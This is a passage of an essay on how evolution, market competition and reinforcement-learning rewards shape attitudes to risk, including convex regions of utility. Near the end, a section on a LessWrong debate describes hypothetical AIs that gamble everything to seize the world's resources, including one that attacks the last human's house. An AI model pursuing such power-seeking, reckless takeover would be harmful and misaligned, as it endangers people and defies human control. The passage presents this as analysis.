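Suppose one type always leaves 2 offspring, and another leaves 1 or 3.6 with equal probability. The risky type averages 2.3. If its members' outcomes are independent, its population multiplies by about 2.3 each generation and soon outnumbers the safe type.

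If a single coin flip decides the outcome for every member of the type, its population multiplies by 1 in some generations and by 3.6 in others. Over many generations, each happens about half the time, so the typical growth per generation is the geometric mean, √(1 × 3.6) ≈ 1.9. This is less than the safe type's growth of 2, so the safe type eventually outnumbers it.

| After 20 generations, starting from one individual | Population |
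|---|---|
| Safe type | 1.05 million |
| Risky type, individual luck (average) | 17.2 million |
| Risky type, shared luck (ten good generations and ten bad) | 0.37 million |

With shared luck, the risky type's average population after 20 generations is also 17.2 million, but that average depends on rare runs of good luck. The risky type's chance of being ahead of the safe type is 41% after 20 generations, about 11% after 200 and less than 1% after 1,000.

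Shared luck can remove a convex region from the utility function that selection favours. Suppose the bird's food depends on the weather, which is the same for all birds of its type, though each has its own need. If they all get 8 units, 16% of them survive each night. If the weather is equally likely to give them all 4 units or all 12, 84% survive in good weather but only 0.13% in bad weather, so the geometric mean survival rate is 3.4%. Under purely aggregate risk, selection favours maximising the average logarithm of f. The logarithm of this S-shaped curve is concave everywhere, so selection favours refusing fair gambles even below 10.

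The foraging explanation has an important limit. A bird that is short of food should take risks only if its neighbours don't all succeed or fail along with it.

### Why a type might prefer to mix

With shared luck, a third type does better than both the safe type and the gamblers through what biologists call bet-hedging. Each member independently gambles with probability 3/8 and otherwise takes the sure 2 offspring. The type averages 2.6 offspring per member in good generations and 1.625 in bad ones, for a geometric mean of 2.06.

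The individuals seem to prefer a mixture to either of its parts. An expected-utility maximiser that cares only about its own number of offspring would never have this preference strictly. Selection can therefore favour the kind of curvature in the probabilities that a trader could exploit with Green's scheme.

Okasha discusses a more extreme example from Robson's 1996 model. In lottery A, one coin flip decides whether everyone leaves 9 offspring or everyone leaves 1. In lottery B, each individual has its own even chance of leaving 8.5 or 1. A dominates B from each individual's point of view. But selection favours a type that always chooses B, because it multiplies by 4.75 per generation, while one that always chooses A has a geometric mean of only 3.

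Okasha explains that we can restore expected utility theory by changing what counts as an outcome. If individuals value their number of offspring relative to the population average, they make the best choices by maximising the expected value of that relative number.

In the bet-hedging population, a member that takes the sure 2 leaves 0.77 times the average number of offspring in good generations and 1.23 times the average in bad ones. One that gambles leaves 1.38 times the average in good generations and 0.62 times the average in bad ones. Both choices have a mean of 1, so neither is better and the mixture is stable. However, an animal would find it hard to keep track of how many offspring everyone else has. Okasha therefore thinks it plausible that evolution produces animals that violate expected utility theory.

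A few experimental results suggest that people dislike shared risk slightly more than risk they face alone. Robson and Robalino describe a task by Oprea and Robalino in which people stack up to 50 boxes and earn money for each one, but earn nothing if a laser fired at a random height hits the stack. People stacked an average of 19.5 boxes when playing alone. They took less risk when the same laser also threatened 30 other people's stacks, even if their choice didn't affect the others. The effect was about as large as the difference between men and women. When people's payoffs were negatively correlated with the others' payoffs, they took slightly more risk than when alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

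The prediction depends on how one models time. Robatto and Szentes showed that the disadvantage of aggregate risk disappears if animals reproduce continuously at rates that don't depend on age. A population with an even chance of two growth rates then grows at their average in the long run, whether or not all the animals share the same luck. Robson and Samuelson found that the distinction between aggregate and idiosyncratic risk generally returns if fertility or mortality depends on age, as it does in humans. Selection then usually favours idiosyncratic risk.

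### Luck that runs in families

Heller and Robson (2021), in *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving*, study luck that passes from parent to child. For example, a child might copy its parent's way of finding food. Luck differs between families but lasts for a while within each one.

Suppose nobody dies, and each individual has a 10% chance of a birth rate of 5% a year and a 90% chance of a birth rate of zero. If children don't inherit their parent's rate, the population grows by 0.5% a year. If they do inherit it, and each individual draws a new rate every 100 years on average, the population grows by 4.1% a year, because the fast-growing families come to make up most of it. If individuals instead draw a new rate every five years on average, growth falls to 0.64%.

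More generally, let xₖ be the possible birth rates, qₖ their probabilities and λ the rate at which individuals draw again. The long-run growth rate g solves

g = λ·Σ qₖxₖ/(λ + g − xₖ).

This growth rate is always above the average birth rate, and also above the highest possible birth rate minus λ, however unlikely that highest rate is. Heritable luck therefore favours long shots, even if extra resources have diminishing returns.

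Suppose an individual that consumes c has a birth rate of √c percent a year, and individuals draw again every 20 years on average. All the options in the table have an average consumption of 2.5.

| Option | Growth if luck isn't inherited | Growth if it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 for sure | 1.58% | 1.58% |
| Even chance of 1 or 4 | 1.50% | 1.55% |
| 5% chance of 50, otherwise nothing | 0.35% | 2.72% |

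When luck is inherited, the fastest-growing type refuses the moderate gamble but accepts the long shot. Heller and Robson suggest that this could explain why people are generally risk averse but buy lottery tickets.

The same equation gives a utility function with mixed attitudes. A lottery grows faster than a sure growth rate g if the average of λx/(λ + g − x) is above g, where x is the birth rate. When the alternative is a sure 2.5 and the other numbers are as in the table, this amounts to maximising the expectation of

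u(c) = 5√c/(6.58 − √c).

This u is concave below a consumption of about 4.8 and convex above it. It becomes infinite at about 43, so any chance of consuming more than that beats the sure 2.5.

That last result requires an unlimited population. A group of 1,000 gains nothing from a one-in-a-million gamble if nobody in it wins. Heller and Robson also ran simulations with 3,000 individuals in 300 dynasties, where everyone in a dynasty drew a new birth rate at the same time. With very little migration between dynasties, most people ended up in a few dynasties that had drawn high birth rates, and the population died out after those dynasties drew low ones. With more migration, the population grew at about the predicted rate.

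### Contests and thresholds for mating

Animals may also benefit from taking risks when only the top-ranked individual reproduces. Suppose the strongest male in a group of ten fathers all the offspring. A male that plays safe has a strength of 10, while one that gambles has a 20% chance of a strength of 12 and otherwise has a strength of 5. Ties are broken at random.

Gambling lowers a male's average strength from 10 to 6.4, but it raises his chance of winning from 10% to 20% if the other nine males all play safe.

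Selection settles where about nine in ten males gamble. If the other nine all gamble, a male that plays safe wins whenever they all fail, which happens 13% of the time, but if he gambles too, his chance is only 10%. As in Robson's model of status, the effect of extra strength depends on how strong the others are, so we can't find the best attitude to risk by looking at just one animal.

Mating can also create a fixed threshold if an individual needs a certain amount of wealth or territory to attract a mate. Together with a survival threshold, this can lead an individual to both gamble and buy insurance, like Friedman and Savage's gambler. Suppose people with less than 4 units of wealth average no surviving children, those with at least 4 but less than 10 average two, and those with 10 or more average three.

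Someone with 5 who faces a 10% chance of losing everything will have 1.8 children on average. Paying 1 for insurance would raise this to 2, although the expected loss is only 0.5. If they faced no such danger, they could spend 1 on a ticket with a 10% chance of paying 6. They would end up with 10 or 4, and their average number of children would rise from 2 to 2.1, although the ticket pays only 0.6 on average. They should refuse a fair coin flip for 5, because losing would leave them with no children.

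These numbers show that reproductive thresholds could produce such attitudes. To establish whether they did, we would need to know how wealth affected the number of surviving children in ancestral populations, and whether people could take such gambles at all.

### An S-shape from limited perception

An S-shaped u can also arise without any need to reach a threshold. Robson and Robalino consider an animal that can't perceive rewards precisely and can tell only which of several dividing points a reward lies above. If two options fall between the same dividing points, it chooses the worse one half the time.

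With one dividing point at the median reward, the animal chooses wrongly 25% of the time. If the point were at the 90th percentile instead, it would choose wrongly 41% of the time, because most pairs of rewards would lie below it. With nine points, the best spacing puts one at every tenth percentile and cuts the error rate to 5%.

Suppose the animal's utility for a reward is the number of dividing points below it. With many points in the best positions, utility is proportional to the reward's percentile. If rewards follow a bell curve centred on 10, u is S-shaped. If the standard deviation is 2, u is exactly the curve that described the bird's chance of surviving the night.

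The two explanations make different predictions if food becomes more plentiful. Suppose rewards now cluster around 14. The dividing points should move up with them, so an animal with limited perception would have a u that is convex at 12 and should take a small fair gamble there. A bird that still needs about 10 has an f that is concave at 12, so it should refuse the same gamble.

However, ranking rewards is different from valuing gambles. If the number of offspring rises linearly with food, the best choice is the gamble with the most food on average. An animal that maximised its average percentile would prefer an even chance of 3 or 12 to a sure 8, giving up 0.5 units of food on average. So efficient perception doesn't by itself explain why selection would favour an S-shaped attitude to risk.

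Netzer, Robson, Steiner and Kocourek offer a possible link, which Robson and Robalino summarise. In their model, an individual's senses distort a gamble's possible outcomes, and the individual receives many noisy signals of the distorted values. If it wrongly believes that all the outcomes are the same, it averages the signals and so values the gamble by the average of the distorted outcomes. Its attitude to risk is then a side effect of this mistake, since an individual that understood how the outcomes were related would be risk neutral in the model.

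There is some direct evidence of S-shaped utility in animals. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz offered two monkeys choices between sure amounts of juice and even-odds gambles. The utility functions fitted to these choices were S-shaped, and they predicted how the monkeys chose between sure amounts and gambles not used in the fitting. When the monkeys received unexpected juice, their dopamine neurons fired at rates that followed a similar curve. This suggests that the curve corresponds to something in the brain, but we can't infer from two monkeys why it evolved or how common it is.

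### Small populations

Selection also favours caution in small populations because the law of large numbers is less reliable there. For idiosyncratic risk, Okasha reports the biologist John Gillespie's approximation that a type's fitness is its average number of offspring minus the variance divided by the population size. In a population of 100, a 1% chance of 100 offspring has a fitness of about 0.01, compared with 1 for a sure single offspring. In a population of 10,000, the gamble has a fitness of about 0.99.

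Computer simulations have tested this with agents that take one gamble in their lives. Each agent inherits a number χ between 0 and 1. It receives 1/χ with probability χ and nothing otherwise, so every gamble has an average payoff of 1. Agents reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and 1% of their offspring receive a new random χ.

If selection had no effect on χ, its average would stay around 0.5. In populations of 100 agents, it rose to about 0.69 after 950 generations, averaged over 1,000 runs, which means the agents evolved a preference for safer gambles. Populations of 5,000 or more showed little or no preference. But a population divided into 128 groups of 128 agents each evolved risk aversion, even when half of each group moved to another group every generation, because agents competed only within their own group.

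The preference for safety weakened or disappeared when agents also received a large fixed payoff or took the gamble many times. It therefore seems most relevant to rare events that greatly affect reproduction, such as competing for a mate.

This effect is probably too weak to remove a large convex region. Gambling raises the hungry bird's chance of surviving from 16% to 42%. If survival counts as one offspring, the variance is at most a quarter, so Gillespie's correction in a population of 100 is at most a quarter of a percentage point. The simulations, by contrast, gave every gamble the same average number of offspring, so even a tiny penalty for variance could decide the result.

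### Did our ancestors live in these conditions?

Each of these models assumes the conditions that produce its result. A modeller who can choose how food turns into offspring, and how much luck individuals share, can explain almost any attitude to risk. Critics call such explanations "just-so stories". Robson replies that evolutionary models should be general and complete, rather than designed to explain one behaviour.

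Generality helps, but it can't replace evidence about the environment. The juncos provide a fairly good test because researchers can measure how much energy a bird needs. They can't as easily find out how resources affected the number of children people had tens of thousands of years ago. The experiment with shared lasers is useful because the evolutionary model predicted an aversion to shared risk that standard economic theory gives no reason to expect. But a dislike of shared losses for social reasons could also explain the result.

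Changing conditions also make evolution less likely to produce one fixed attitude to risk. Suppose birds can always choose between a certain 11 units of food and an even chance of 4 or 18, with each bird's outcome independent of the others'. Half of all nights are cold, and the cold raises the birds' average need from 10 to 14.

| Type of bird | Survival on a warm night | Survival on a cold night | Geometric mean |
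|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the sure 11 | 69% | 7% | 21% |
| Always gambles | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| Gambles only on cold nights | 69% | 49% | 58% |

The type that responds to the temperature does best. Robson and Robalino show more generally that selection favours this flexibility when animals can observe a change in conditions that affects which gamble is better. We can still describe the flexible bird as maximising expected utility, but its utility function must depend on temperature as well as food.

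Heller and Robson argue that attitudes to risk change slowly, so people may keep a taste for long shots even if richer people no longer have more children. If people instead inherited a way of adjusting to their surroundings, someone who buys lottery tickets today may be responding to present circumstances. To tell which explanation fits modern people, we would need to see whether they lose interest in long shots when their circumstances change.

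## Do growth and market competition eliminate agents with convex regions?

Competition for wealth resembles natural selection because agents that do well in one round have more to bet with in the next. An agent that keeps taking risks might go broke or end up owning nearly everything. Whether agents with convex regions can last depends on where the convex region ends and on what counts as lasting, though some people conclude that they can't.

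### Staking everything on a good bet

Suppose agents can repeatedly make an even-money bet that they win 60% of the time. If an agent stakes everything in every round, its expected wealth grows by 20% a round and reaches 6.2 times its starting wealth after ten rounds. But by then only 0.6% of such agents have any money left, each with 1,024 times what it started with.

If an agent instead stakes a fraction f of its wealth each time, a win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds it wins about 60% of its bets, so the logarithm of its wealth grows per round by about

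0.6·ln(1 + f) + 0.4·ln(1 − f).

This is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. John Kelly published the general rule in 1956, and 20% is the Kelly fraction for this bet. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would choose the same stake.

| Share of wealth staked | Typical growth per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds | Average wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
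| 10% | 1.5% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 | 50.5 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 0.8 | 2,200 |
| 100% | total loss | 0 | 83 million |

All the agents in the table start with 1. Those that stake 40% typically lose money, although every bet is in their favour.

Whether agents that stake everything are eliminated depends on whether we count agents or wealth. Suppose 1,000 of them compete with 1,000 Kelly bettors, each agent starts with 1, and their luck is independent. After ten rounds, we expect about six all-in agents to remain, with about 6,200 between them, and the Kelly bettors to have about 1,480 in total. Over 99% of the all-in agents would be gone, but the survivors would own about four-fifths of the wealth.

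After 20 rounds there is a 96% chance that none of the thousand all-in agents is left. In the other 4% of cases, at least one has over a million, and the Kelly bettors have about 2,200 between them. Most all-in agents go broke almost at once, yet the type's expected wealth is always higher than that of the Kelly bettors. A larger population would delay extinction, but if all its members' bets depended on the same event, the whole type would have only a 0.6% chance of lasting ten rounds.

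### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson argued for decades that Kelly's result gives nobody a reason to follow Kelly's betting rule. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* (1971), he complained that authorities had repeatedly been tempted to think that maximising expected log wealth at each stage approximately maximises the expected utility of final wealth.

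An agent that values money linearly is a counterexample. Over ten rounds, staking everything each round gives it an expected utility of 6.2, compared with 1.5 for staking the Kelly fraction. Over 100 rounds the gap is far larger. The Kelly bettor will almost certainly finish ahead, but this agent also cares how far ahead it would be in the rare cases where it wins every round.

More cautious agents also have reason to reject Kelly's rule. An agent with u(w) = −1/w would stake about 10% on the 60% bet, roughly half the Kelly fraction. William Ziemba, a finance professor who corresponded with Samuelson about this, writes in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth investing* (2016) that Samuelson seemed to think this function fits the data better than the logarithm.

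Ziemba accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He describes a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with an average profit of 14% on the stake. The simulation had 1,000 runs, and investors started each run with 1,000.

| | Kelly stakes | Half the Kelly stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Runs that made money | 87% | 95% |
| Runs that multiplied wealth by more than 100 | 16.6% | 0.1% |
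| Lowest final wealth | 18 | 145 |

One Kelly investor therefore lost 98% of its money over 700 favourable bets. The benefit of a higher long-run growth rate can also take many bets to appear. In the 60% bet, someone who stakes 20% has only about a 70% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 10% after 100 rounds, and about a 94% chance after 1,000. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance with the Geometric Mean Strategy* finds that the number of plays needed is especially large for risky business ventures and undiversified speculation, though a moderate number can be enough when risk is low.

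None of this contradicts the prediction about who ends up rich. Samuelson conceded in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* that the log maximiser would almost certainly "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". But he argued that maximising long-run growth is itself a preference, which other people needn't share. An agent can therefore be rational to reject Kelly's rule and still lose its place in the market as a result.

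The same is true of firms. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) summarises a model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm maximises the expected discounted value of the dividends it pays its owners. The best policy limits how much the firm keeps in reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Firms that keep more in reserve last longer, but the expected discounted value of their dividends is lower.

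### A population that splits

Unlike the agents that stake everything, an agent with a convex region in the middle of its utility function u risks only part of its wealth. In the worked example, an agent with 60 takes a fair gamble that leaves it with either 20 or 100, then refuses all further fair bets. If 1,000 such agents can make fair bets of any size, about 500 end up with 20 and about 500 with 100. Their total wealth stays about the same, and none is broke.

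An agent with u = w², which is convex everywhere, never wants to stop taking fair bets. If 1,000 of these agents start with 60 and take a fair double-or-nothing bet ten times, we expect one of them to have 61,440 and the others to have nothing. On average, they still have 60 each. Both populations are equally willing to take the first bet, but only in this one do nearly all the agents lose everything.

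The split population can still fall behind if favourable bets are available. In the worked example, an agent that has 60 and treats each round as its last will stake 40 on the 60% bet, giving it a 60% chance of reaching 100 and a 40% chance of falling to 20. At 100, each unit staked would add 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to its expected utility and subtract 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so it stops betting. It also stops at 20, where each unit staked would add 0.6 and subtract 1.2.

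The average wealth of these agents stays at 68. Kelly bettors who also start with 60 average about 3,030 after 100 rounds. If the two groups are the same size, the agents with the convex region own about 2% of the total wealth by then, although all of them are still solvent. They fall behind because they are too cautious at 20 and 100, not because they gambled at 60.

The result changes if the agent looks further ahead. With 100 in hand and seven rounds to go, it would rather stake everything in every round than never bet. It has a 2.8% chance of winning all seven rounds, which would leave it with 12,800 and a utility of 6,530. The expected utility is 182.8, slightly more than the 180 it gets by keeping its money. Other plans may be better still. The agent accepts a 97.2% chance of losing everything because u is linear above 100, which makes it risk neutral there, and not because of the convex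 region below 100.

If u instead grew like a logarithm above 100, an agent with many rounds to go would bet roughly like a Kelly bettor, because nearly all its expected utility would depend on how it valued very large sums. Long-run growth therefore depends mainly on the shape of the utility function at high wealth, and much less on a convex region that the agent will soon leave behind.

### When log investors take over

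Kelly's bettors face fixed odds, but in a market the odds depend on what other people buy. As some traders get richer, they move prices towards their own opinions.

In Lawrence Blume and David Easley's 1992 model of this question, traders buy claims that each pay out in one state of the world. Suppose each period has an independent 60% chance of rain, and all traders reinvest the same share of their wealth. Trader A puts 60% of its investment into claims on rain and 40% into claims on dry weather, while trader B puts half into each. If they start equally rich, the price of a claim on rain is 0.55, the average of the shares they invest in it. After rain, A owns 0.5 × 0.6/0.55 = 54.5% of the wealth. After dry weather, it owns 44.4%.

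The ratio of A's wealth to B's is multiplied by 1.2 when it rains and by 0.8 when it doesn't. These are the same multipliers as for a Kelly bettor who stakes 20%, so the ratio typically grows by 2% a round. A eventually owns nearly everything, and the price of a claim on rain approaches 0.60. A divides its money between the states according to their true probabilities, as a trader with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility would.

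In this model, a trader whose utility is convex everywhere would bet all its money on whichever state offers it the best gamble. It would lose everything the first time the other state occurred, so repeated trading ruins it with probability 1.

However, many sensible traders also do badly in the model. Suppose that even-money bets on rain are available and the true chance of rain is 60%. A log investor who mistakenly thinks the chance is 58% will stake 16% of its wealth, which will typically grow by 1.9% a round. An investor with u(w) = −1/w who knows the true chance will stake about 10% and typically grow its wealth by only 1.5% a round, so it will tend to end up poorer than the mistaken investor. Blume and Easley point out that traders with rational rules can even lose out to traders whose rules are inconsistent with rationality.

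### When only beliefs and patience matter

The 1992 result applies to traders who save at the same rate. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) lets traders choose how much to save and reaches a different conclusion. Among traders with the same discount factor (the weight they give to the next period relative to this one), those who make accurate predictions prosper and the others lose their wealth. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extends this result to every Pareto-optimal allocation, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In a bounded economy with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event, attitudes to risk have no effect on who survives.

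The proof relies on how traders plan their consumption. Let β be a trader's discount factor, p(σ) the probability it gives to a history σ of t periods, and q(σ) the price of consumption after that history. At the trader's best plan,

βᵗ·p(σ)·u′(c) = k·q(σ),

where c is its consumption and k is a constant that depends on how rich it is. Two traders A and B face the same prices, so if they are equally patient,

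u′(c) for B ÷ u′(c) for A = constant × (p(σ) for A ÷ p(σ) for B).

Suppose A's beliefs are correct and B's aren't. As the history gets longer, the ratio of the probability A gave it to the probability B gave it grows without limit, and so does the right-hand side. A's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because the economy has only so much to consume. B's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, so B's consumption falls to zero.

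If both traders have correct beliefs, the ratio stays constant and both survive. Risk aversion affects only how fast traders with mistaken beliefs disappear. For example, if A correctly thinks the chance of rain is 60% and B thinks it is 50%, A's consumption typically grows by 2% a period relative to B's when both have logarithmic utility, and by 1% when both have u(c) = −1/c.

Patience can make up for inaccurate beliefs. If trader B has a discount factor of 0.98 and trader A has one of 0.95, B gains about 3% a period from its patience and loses 2% from its inaccurate beliefs, so B ends up with nearly everything.

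The proof assumes that u is concave, so it doesn't cover agents with mixed risk attitudes, even though the result seems to favor them. If u is convex around c, a plan that satisfies the first equation may be the worst one nearby instead of the best. If u has both convex and concave regions, the same marginal utility can occur at several levels of consumption. In a later paper on asset prices, Blume and Easley explicitly assume that u is strictly concave and that its slope becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. They also show that the earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient.

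The argument might extend to some agents with convex regions. An agent that can make fair bets of any size evaluates everything else by the concave envelope û. Suppose we change the worked example so that u is infinitely steep near zero, but leave the convex region unchanged. A trader with this u, correct beliefs and the same patience as its competitors should survive. Its marginal utility along û would stay in a fixed ratio to theirs, so its consumption couldn't fall to zero. It would sometimes consume 20 and sometimes 100. Blume and Easley's theorem doesn't cover this case, because û has a straight segment, but the reasoning is similar. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent whose convex region reaches all the way down to zero.

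### When risk attitudes matter again

The claim that risk attitudes don't matter also depends on markets being complete. Blume and Easley found that when markets are incomplete, the shape of utility can affect who survives. For example, traders who are too optimistic about an asset may push its price so high that better-informed traders prefer to spend more now and save less. This is the right choice for the informed traders, but they save so little that they eventually disappear. Incomplete markets seem closer to reality, because real people can't trade claims on every event in their lives.

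*Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) shows that accurate traders win if either the economy's resources or traders' relative risk aversion is bounded, and that this result can't be extended much further. In other economies, survival depends on how a trader's forecasting errors compare with attitudes to risk.

A type can also survive when almost all its members fail. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) describes an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. Each period, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. One group of traders can see what is in the urn, so they always know the correct odds. Each trader in the other group has a fixed opinion about the chance of red, and together these opinions cover every value from 0 to 1.

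The share of red draws eventually settles, and a few stubborn traders turn out to have been almost exactly right about it. Taken together, the stubborn group assigns each sequence of draws the same probability as the informed group does. If everyone's utility is less curved than a logarithm, such as a square root, the stubborn group also saves more. It ends up with all the wealth, although every trader in it has incorrect beliefs and most lose nearly everything. So risk attitudes can determine which group survives even when everyone is risk averse.

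Easley and Yang, in *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, also study investors with kinked preferences, who differ from others only in being loss averse. For realistic parameter values, the loss-averse investors are driven out of the market, though it may take a long time. Loss aversion makes people more cautious around a reference point, so this result doesn't show what would happen to investors who seek risk.

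### Markets with traders who like risk

We can only ask whether risk-seeking traders survive in a market if there are prices at which supply equals demand, and there may be none. Suppose there are two equally likely states. A trader with logarithmic utility holds claims that pay 50 in each state, and a risk lover with u = w² holds claims that pay 10 in each. If claims on the two states have the same price, the risk lover wants 20 in one state and nothing in the other, while the log trader wants 50 in both, so supply doesn't equal demand in either state. If claims on one state are cheaper, the two traders together want more of them than exist. With many small risk lovers instead of one, supply could equal demand at equal prices, because half of them could bet on each state.

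Araujo, Chateauneuf and colleagues (2018), in *General Equilibrium with Uncertainty Loving Preferences*, show that an equilibrium exists even with only a few traders if total wealth varies enough between states and the risk-averse traders own enough of it. Slides from their earlier talk, *General Equilibrium with Risk Loving, Friedman-Savage and other Preferences* (2015), give a two-state example in which one trader has log utility and the other has u = w². There, total wealth must differ between the states by at least the risk lover's wealth in the two states added together.

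Suppose the log trader now has 70 in the first state and 30 in the second. Total wealth is 80 in the first state and 40 in the second, and this difference of 40 is more than the required 20. A claim on the first state costs about 0.42 and a claim on the second about 0.58.

| Trader | Before trading | After trading | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility | 70 or 30 | 56 or 40 | 50 | 48 |
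| u = w² | 10 or 10 | 24 or 0 | 10 | 12 |

The risk lover gets better than fair odds because the log trader will pay to get rid of risk. This differs from the case where a trader sold gambles to a risk lover at the worst price the risk lover would accept. In other examples in the slides, risk lovers reduce the volatility of asset returns, and limiting how much risk they can take increases that volatility.

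The results extend to traders with Friedman and Savage's curve if the risk-averse traders have much more wealth in some states than in others. In one example, a trader with this curve behaves more like a risk lover as it gets richer.

These models have only one round of trading, so they can't show which agents survive over time. If the risk lover could repeat the same deal, its expected wealth would grow by 20% a round. But it would have an even chance of losing everything in each round, so it would almost certainly go broke eventually.

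### Do convex agents gamble themselves away?

Users of the forum LessWrong have debated a similar question about artificial agents. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, by mako yass, describes an agent whose utility doubles with each extra unit of resources. In one story, an AI of this kind controls almost the whole world but still attacks the last human's house, even though the attack has only a 1-in-80-billion chance of success and will destroy everything if it fails.

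One commenter found this reassuring because such agents would keep taking enormous risks until they lost everything, and more intelligent ones would lose it faster. The commenter concluded that we would almost never have to bargain with a powerful one.

Others thought it was more complicated, because an agent might believe that resources are limited, and then it wouldn't keep doubling its bets forever. Suppose the agent has 10 of the world's 1,000 units. Its favourite fair gamble is a 1% chance of getting all of them. If it wins, it stops betting because there is nothing left to win. If the world had only 20 units, half of these agents would win.

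This changes which agents we should expect to meet. Suppose 100 of these agents each have 10 units of resources and put everything into a pot that one of them wins. (Another commenter suggested that two such agents might "trade" by flipping a coin for everything they own.) Ninety-nine of them are now powerless, as the first commenter predicted, but the winner controls the whole world. An agent picked at random would probably be harmless, even though every unit of resources would belong to a convex agent.

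Another reply was that an agent usually needs somebody to gamble with. If it could take what everyone else had, it would have no reason to bet for it, and might prefer to make its victory as likely as possible. This is a fair objection to the example of an agent in an endless casino, but some gambles don't need a counterparty, such as launching a risky project or attacking a stronger rival. One commenter suggested that an AI might take huge risks early on to reach distant stars before they were out of range. They accepted that most such agents probably wouldn't survive that stage, but doubted that this was certain enough to justify not preparing for them. They also thought that chances to gain a lot by risking one's life might not be very common, and that an AI with many copies of itself would find it hard to risk its life at all.

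Several people brought up Kelly betting. One wondered whether any rational maximiser that bets repeatedly would end up with concave preferences. Another replied that Kelly betting is best in the long run for every agent that prefers more money, because it maximises total money. That reply repeats the fallacy Samuelson complained about. An agent with convex utility will still stake everything on the 60% bet even if it understands the mathematics, because the Kelly bettor's near-certain lead doesn't make up for missing the largest prizes.

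The first commenter's prediction therefore requires a long series of gambles. The discussion also touched on the difference between repeated play and single bets. If convex agents each get only one chance to double their resources on a fair coin flip, half of them succeed. Ruin becomes nearly certain only if they can keep betting. Even then, the type could last if new convex agents appeared as quickly as the old ones went broke.

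## What does training do to a machine agent's risk attitudes?

Natural selection gives animals an attitude to risking food that depends on how food turns into offspring. Reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward, works similarly. It makes the agent risk-neutral about reward, so the agent's attitude to risking money, or any other resource, follows the curve of reward against the amount of that resource. Developers can therefore train mixed risk attitudes without meaning to. They can also aim for a particular attitude, but they would have to teach it with small prizes and hope that it carries over to large ones.

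### Five rewards for the same work

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the agent's expected return, which is the average total reward per attempt. If R(w) is the reward for ending with w units of some resource, training favours the choices with the highest E[R(w)]. This is expected utility theory with R in place of the utility function u.

Suppose a programming agent can approach a task in two ways. The careful approach always produces a program that passes 80 of 100 tests. The bold approach produces one that passes either 60 or all 100, with equal probability.

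| Reward | Average for the careful approach | Average for the bold approach |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 for passing at least 90 tests, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 for passing at least 70 tests, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share passed by the better of two attempts | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Share passed by the worse of two attempts | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A pass mark makes the agent seek risk when the careful approach would fall short and avoid it when that approach would pass. The bird that needed a fixed amount of food to survive the night was in the same position. If the pass mark varies unpredictably between tasks, the average reward can be an S-shaped function of the number of tests passed, convex below the most common marks and concave above them.

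Rewarding the better of two attempts never makes the agent cautious. If the other attempt scores Y, a score of x in this one earns an expected reward of E[max(x, Y)]. The slope of this function at x is the chance that Y is below x, which can't fall as x rises, so the function is convex everywhere. With enough attempts, the agent will accept a lower average score per attempt. If a bold approach passed all 100 tests 30% of the time and 50 otherwise, it would average 65, but the best of three attempts would average 83.

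This reward also introduces curvature in the probabilities. If one attempt has a chance q of reaching some score, the chance that at least one of two attempts reaches it is 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q². This is the risk function of the hopeful agent, from whom a trader could take money for certain. Rewarding the worse of two attempts gives q², the risk function of the cautious agent. Both rankings are reasonable in training, because the agent really does have two attempts and the curvature disappears if we list their results as pairs. But an agent that kept the hopeful ranking when it had only one attempt, and applied it afresh at each stage of a trade, would be vulnerable to Green's scheme.

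An agent with several attempts can also do better by mixing when each attempt either passes or fails. Suppose approach A solves 60% of problems, approach B solves the other 40%, and the agent can't tell which kind of problem it has. With one attempt, it should always choose A. If it has two attempts, can't coordinate them and needs only one success, it does best by choosing A with a 60% chance each time. It then solves 76% of problems, rather than the 60% it would solve by always choosing A. For the same reason, the animals that shared the same luck did better when they hedged their bets.

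### Averages and worst cases in language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns from people's judgements to score responses. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give the standard objective as

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the score of a response, π is the model in training and π_ref is the model before this stage. KL measures how far the probabilities of the responses have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving them.

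The first term is risk-neutral in reward, but the penalty is nonlinear in the response probabilities. Suppose two responses both score 1, π_ref gives each half the time, and β is 0.1. Always giving the first response has a penalty of 0.1 × ln 2, so the objective is 0.93. Giving each response half the time has no penalty, so the objective is 1. Training therefore favours a mixture of the two responses over always giving either one. The penalty affects only how the model spreads probability across responses. For any fixed response, the objective depends on the average score and not on how much the score might vary.

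Some developers want a model that avoids rare but very harmful responses, even if its average score is lower. They can train it on the average score of the worst fraction of its responses, which is called conditional value at risk. Suppose one model's responses score 1 nine times in ten and −5 otherwise, while another model's responses always score 0.3. The first model has the better average, 0.4. But the worst fifth of its responses average −2, so training on the worst fifth favours the second.

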